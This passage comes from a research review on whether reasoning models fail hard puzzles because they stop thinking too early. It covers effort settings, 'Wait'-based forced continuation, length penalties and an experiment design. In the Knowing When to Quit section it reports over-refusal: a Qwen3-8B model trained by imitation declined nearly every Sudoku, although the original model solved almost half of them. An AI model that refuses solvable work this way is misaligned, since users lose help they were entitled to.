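A learned habit and a judgement about the particular problem can produce the same short trace. To tell them apart, experimenters could change how hard a puzzle looks without changing the work it requires, or the reverse. For example, they could start a twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi with the nine largest disks already on the third peg, so that only seven moves remain. A model that habitually abbreviates twelve-disk puzzles might still describe the general method, while a model that estimates the remaining work should simply write the moves.

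Another test would compare puzzles of the same size and wording. A model can regularly solve one Tents grid and never solve another of the same size. If the model judges each grid's difficulty, its traces for the two should differ in length, and the difference should appear early. If it responds only to size, the traces should begin and end in much the same way, except when the model stops because it has found a solution.

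*Knowing When to Quit* reports a similar experiment, but on refusals instead of trace length. The researchers taught Qwen3-8B to decline Countdown puzzles in two ways, then tested it on Sudoku, which it hadn't practised. In the first, the model imitated a fixed set of correct solutions and refusals. In the second, reinforcement learning gave it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so declining scores better when p is below 50%. The researchers also turned the model's failed attempts into extra examples by replacing the wrong answer with an apology and a summary of its progress.

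| Version of Qwen3-8B | Countdown accuracy | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku failures that gave a wrong answer instead of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7% | 46.9% | 89% |
| Imitation of solutions and refusals | 59.1% | 0% | 5% |
| Reinforcement learning with added refusals | 61.0% | 46.3% | 43% |

The model trained by imitation declined almost every Sudoku, although the original had solved nearly half of them. It had learned to decline, but not how to tell when it should on a new kind of puzzle. After reinforcement learning, the model declined many puzzles it would otherwise have got wrong and solved about as many as before, which looks much more like judging each puzzle. However, a model with 14 billion parameters lost about six points of Sudoku accuracy after reinforcement learning. The imitation training also used a much higher learning rate, which may be part of why that model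 declined so many puzzles.

Refusals can shorten the average trace. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, confident wrong answers to puzzles beyond the model's ability used two to three times as many tokens as appropriate refusals. But even the 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to quit through reinforcement learning wrote more as Countdown got harder. Its responses averaged 1,804 tokens with four numbers, 4,188 with six and 6,156 with eight. The original model failed on more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles but still solved some, so response length could still decline on larger puzzles.

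## Whether more thinking would rescue the answer

A model that stops early on a hard puzzle might have solved it by continuing, or it might have failed anyway and only used more tokens. Some other weakness, such as trouble following long procedures, might also cause both the short trace and the wrong answer. Average token counts can't distinguish between these possibilities, because in each case the short traces and the failures occur on the same puzzles. To find out, researchers have to vary the amount of thinking and check whether the answers change.

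### More effort on the same puzzles

The easiest way to make a model think more is to raise its effort setting. Estermann and Wattenhofer ran o3-mini on the Tents puzzle at low, medium and high effort. Token use rose more steeply with grid size at higher settings, and the model solved grids as large as 10 by 10 only at high effort. At high effort, it also used more tokens on small grids that it could already solve at lower settings.

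o3-mini solved some grids only at high effort, which is evidence that too little thinking can cause failures near the limit of a model's ability. However, the experiment was small, and the effort setting may change how the model works as well as how much it writes. High effort also only raised the limit. o3-mini solved none of the grids of more than 100 cells on which its thinking declined, at any setting. In the Apple study, o3-mini's thinking declined at both medium and high effort.

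More thinking can also make a model miss questions it would otherwise get right. On the theory-of-mind test HiToM, where o3 did worse at higher effort, Gong and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with thinking turned on and off. At the deepest level of nested beliefs, the model solved 58 questions in both modes. Turning thinking on let it solve 49 more but made it miss 39 that it solved with thinking off, for a net gain of ten. The study's limit of 2,048 output tokens may have caused some of those misses.

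### Suppressing the closing marker

Forced continuation lengthens a trace more directly. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Then, whenever the model produced the marker that ends its trace, their software replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it rereads the question and finds three.

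Suppressing the model's end-of-thinking token so that it kept reasoning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains flattened out by the sixth suppression, and too many suppressions could send the model into a repetitive loop.

Muennighoff and colleagues also varied the text they added, suppressing the marker twice in each run. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions.

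| Text added | 2024 AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| None, marker suppressed | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Most of these differences are tiny. Adding "Wait" gained one problem on the AIME and four questions on GPQA. But suppressing the marker without adding a word didn't improve any of the three scores, and it lowered the MATH-500 score by 14 problems. The extra tokens alone don't seem to have helped, so the gains may depend on a word that prompts the model to reconsider.

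*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a special token to replace "Wait" as the cue to keep thinking. The token produced larger gains than "Wait" where "Wait" already helped, but no statistically significant gain where it didn't.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pushed the method much further by repeatedly adding "Wait" to traces from three small models trained on R1's output, on three maths tests. In one combination of model and test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. They report the same rise and fall in every combination. Their curves also include runs with capped thinking, so part of the rise may come from loosening the cap.

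They suggest that longer thinking makes the answers more varied without making the reasoning better. In their simplified model, each answer is a point on a line. The answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward around the best answer. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and s is the sum of their variances, the expected reward is

exp(−d² ÷ 2s) ÷ √(2πs)

This is largest when s = d². More variety therefore helps a model whose typical answer is far from the best one, up to a point, and hurts a model whose typical answer is already close. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers did become more varied with each added "Wait".

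On this account, it would be better to use the tokens for separate attempts and take a majority vote, which Ghosal and colleagues found to be up to about 20% more accurate for the same number of tokens. But random variety would help little on a large Tower of Hanoi, because a slightly different list of 255 moves would almost certainly contain a mistake too. The account also doesn't rule out simpler causes of the drop, such as the loops that Muennighoff and colleagues saw.

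### Letting a trace run on naturally

Long thinking looks more useful in experiments that let a model decide when to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, paused traces every 512 tokens and copied them. They ended the thinking in each copy and asked for an answer, which showed what the model would have answered at that point. The original traces continued undisturbed.

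For traces still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the extra thinking improved accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20.0 in a 7-billion-parameter one. Yet accuracy among the unfinished traces fell over the same range, because the traces that finished early were mostly right. For example, if three of four traces have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the unfinished traces drops from 75% to 50%, even though no answer has changed.

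This can explain many reports that accuracy falls with length, but not the drop that Ghosal and colleagues found, because they extended every trace, not only those still running. Their drop more likely came from repeatedly preventing the models from stopping. Zhou and colleagues let the 1.5-billion-parameter model continue from 379 points where it already had the right answer and stop by itself, and it lost the answer only 3.6% of the time.

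Further thinking could even repair a mistake. At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a false correction that gave a wrong answer. If they asked for an answer immediately, the model was right 32.2% of the time. If they let it continue, it was right 93.6% of the time, close to the 94.4% it scored without the false correction. But the model had already solved these maths problems, so it could check the false answer against correct work. On towers of eight or more disks, Claude often stayed with an early wrong solution.

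Cutting some of the thinking can be harmless too. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the scores of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in a small model from the R1 family. This saved about 1,000 tokens per response on MATH-500, and accuracy stayed about the same at all five difficulty levels. By contrast, when Sheng and colleagues shortened traces by steering activations, accuracy generally fell. The effect of shortening a trace therefore seems to depend on what the model leaves out.

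All these interventions used problems that the models could often solve. They show that a model can stop too soon or too late on such problems. Past the accuracy collapse, a model solves almost no puzzles, so forcing it to keep thinking can do little to lower its success rate, but whether this would raise the rate is an open question.

### What Apple's checks leave open

Shojaee and colleagues ran three checks on whether their models could do better, but none of the checks extended a reasoning trace that the model would have ended early.

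"The Illusion of Thinking" compared thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and of DeepSeek's models at equal total numbers of tokens. A non-thinking model writes less per attempt, so it gets more attempts. The comparison used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over the four puzzles. The non-thinking models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the thinking models did better on medium ones, and both failed on hard ones however many tokens they got.

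This is good evidence that simply spending more tokens on hard puzzles doesn't help. But the extra tokens went into more attempts, and the model could still end each one early. Suppose a puzzle needs a trace of 30,000 tokens and the model always stops by 12,000. Ten attempts would use up to 120,000 tokens, but none would be long enough.

Repeated attempts can also miss a small chance of success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

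pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 25 attempts will include a success only 22% of the time. Even with an 11% chance per attempt, it would fail all 25 about one time in twenty.

The second check was to put a solution procedure in the prompt. This hardly changed the point of collapse on the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. For the Tower of Hanoi, the procedure is the standard recursive method, which the models could probably already produce, so including it may have added little.

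The procedure for Checker Jumping tells the model to try each checker's possible moves in turn and to backtrack whenever it gets stuck. Even with the procedure, the model still has to search for the solution, and the search could take far more tokens than the solution itself. A model that stops too early could fail for that reason alone.

Their comparison covers only accuracy, so it also doesn't show whether the procedure changed how long the traces were. A model given a method in its prompt might even think less, because it no longer has to look for one.

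The third check, running R1 at temperature zero, did not remove the collapse either. At this setting, the model ends its trace the first time the closing marker is the top-scoring token. Ordinary sampling can end the trace earlier, by picking the marker when it ranks second or third, or later, by passing over it when it ranks first. Temperature zero can therefore make a trace longer or shorter, so the check gives little evidence about what a longer trace would do.

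In a test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two cooperating copies of Gemini used many tokens and still failed, which shows that using many tokens is not enough by itself. But the copies mostly moved disks back and forth, so we can't infer from their failure what a longer attempt at the full solution would achieve.

### The best length for a problem

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual relation between trace length and performance as an inverted U, with accuracy highest at some middle length. If a problem has such a best length, the question is whether the model's shrinking traces fall short of it.

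Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied what determines this best length. They used ten tasks that can each be described as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving from one state to the next. For example, a machine that checks whether 00110 contains an even or odd number of ones needs only two states, "even" and "odd", but takes five steps, one for each digit.

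For each task, they varied the number of steps and the number of states separately. The best trace length had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of steps but only 0.23 with the number of states. The figures were similar for R1 (0.76 and 0.22) and o3-mini (0.73 and 0.37). Long traces therefore seem most useful for keeping track of a long sequence of steps.

On the Tower of Hanoi, the number of steps roughly doubles with each disk. If the same relation held past the point of collapse, the best thinking length would keep growing while the model's traces got shorter. This is the best argument that short thinking contributes to failure on this puzzle, where a short trace may not have room for the full list of moves.

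But Lee and colleagues chose problem sizes that the models could largely solve. If a model fails at every trace length, it has no best length. The researchers also didn't control trace length. Most models ran at temperature zero, where each problem produces essentially one trace, so the long and short traces came from different problems. Some long traces may have been wrong because those problems were harder.

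Such natural variation in length can be misleading. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled their model's traces on the AIME until each was under a given length limit, accuracy was higher with tighter limits. But when they forced the traces to be longer on the same test, accuracy also went up. They suspect that short traces tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start. If so, length partly reflected how well an attempt was going, and cutting a struggling attempt short wouldn't have made it correct.

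The best length is still useful for choosing among finished answers. Lee and colleagues predicted it from the numbers of steps and states, then discarded answers whose lengths were too far from the prediction. This raised R1's accuracy from 94.3% to 97.0% and o3-mini's from 96.3% to 97.5%. The gain came from selecting among finished answers, so it doesn't show that changing an answer's length would improve it.

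In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted maths questions by how often three Qwen3 models solved them. On questions that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest when an answer was near the average length of the model's correct answers, and lower when it was much shorter or longer. On questions that the model solved at most 25% of the time, accuracy was low at every length.

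He et al. conclude that extra tokens bring little benefit once a model can't solve a question. This result is less surprising than it looks, because they put questions in the hardest group when the model usually failed them, so average accuracy in that group had to be low. They also compared the length of each trace with the average length of correct answers to the same question. Questions the model never solved have no such average and were presumably excluded, although they are the closest equivalent to a puzzle past the collapse.

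Their training experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the length of the traces. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward penalty proportional to length, whether the answer was right or wrong. Its traces got shorter at every difficulty level. Accuracy on the hardest questions mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, and it improved on many questions that the model had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. The tokens it stopped writing on the hardest questions had apparently done little good. But training changes more than length, and the result doesn't show what longer traces would do.

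The larger Qwen3-4B responded differently to the same reward. Its traces shortened at first, then grew again as training continued, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. This is evidence against a simple version of the length-pressure explanation, in which penalizing wrong answers reliably makes them short. He and colleagues suspect that the continued pressure damaged the model's ability to complete a solution and made it produce more incoherent text. When they rewarded length instead, the traces grew, but later in training the growth coincided with more repetition.

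Extra tokens are most likely to help when a model can sometimes solve a problem and its trace is too short for the steps required. If the model never solves a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, that puzzle meets only the second condition. Only an experiment on such puzzles can show whether a longer trace could help the model solve them.

### How to separate cause from symptom

A suitable experiment would use R1 or the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its output. Both showed the decline in the Apple study, and because their weights are public, anyone can suppress the marker that ends their thinking. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders this control over o3-mini, the model with the clearest decline.

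The researchers would first run the model normally on puzzles of increasing size, keep every run, find the size at which thinking peaks, and choose several larger sizes. Towers of nine and ten disks would work if thinking peaks before nine disks, because the token budget leaves plenty of room for two full lists of moves. A puzzle with a short solution, such as Checker Jumping with five checkers of each colour (35 moves), would show whether the results depend on long answers. The researchers should also include sizes that the model solves about half the time, to check that the method can help when more thinking is useful.

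For each puzzle, the model would think until it first produced the closing marker. The researchers would then copy the trace up to that point and continue it in different ways:

- In the control, the model closes the trace and answers as usual.
- In one extended version, the software suppresses the marker without adding any text until the trace reaches a set length, such as the length one would expect if thinking had kept growing with puzzle size.
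- In another, it also adds "Wait" each time, to separate the effect of more tokens from that of a prompt to reconsider.
- For comparison, the model spends the same number of extra tokens on new attempts from scratch.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether continuing helps by starting the control and extended versions from exactly the same trace, so a consistent difference between them must come from the continuation. The researchers could also cut the extended traces at several points and ask for repeated answers at each, as in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), to see where any improvement begins.

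Researchers who test longer thinking should measure both accuracy and the position of the first wrong move. If the model still fails but gets 150 moves right instead of 50, the extra thinking has helped even though the success rate is still zero. They should count correct lists that stop early separately from lists with a wrong move. They also need enough runs to detect a small improvement. If longer thinking raised the success rate from zero to 10%, 25 runs would produce no successes about one time in fourteen, while 100 runs would almost always produce at least one.

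If the extended traces produce more correct answers, or if the first mistake comes later, stopping early was part of the cause of failure. If neither changes, the researchers need to read the extra text. If the model only looped or kept describing the general pattern, it didn't really work on the puzzle for longer, so the result would be little evidence of what more reasoning could do. But if it worked through new moves and still made its first mistake at the same point, more thinking probably wouldn't have led to a correct answer.

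Two more tests could then help distinguish whether stopping early was harmless or whether the short thinking and the failure had the same cause. The researchers could cut the original traces in half before asking for an answer. If the first mistake still comes at the same point, the second half of the thinking contributed nothing, and stopping even earlier would only have saved tokens. They could also change a suspected shared cause, for instance by telling the model that it has room to write out every move. If this produces longer traces and better answers where forced continuation didn't, the model's expectation about space probably caused both the short thinking and the failure.
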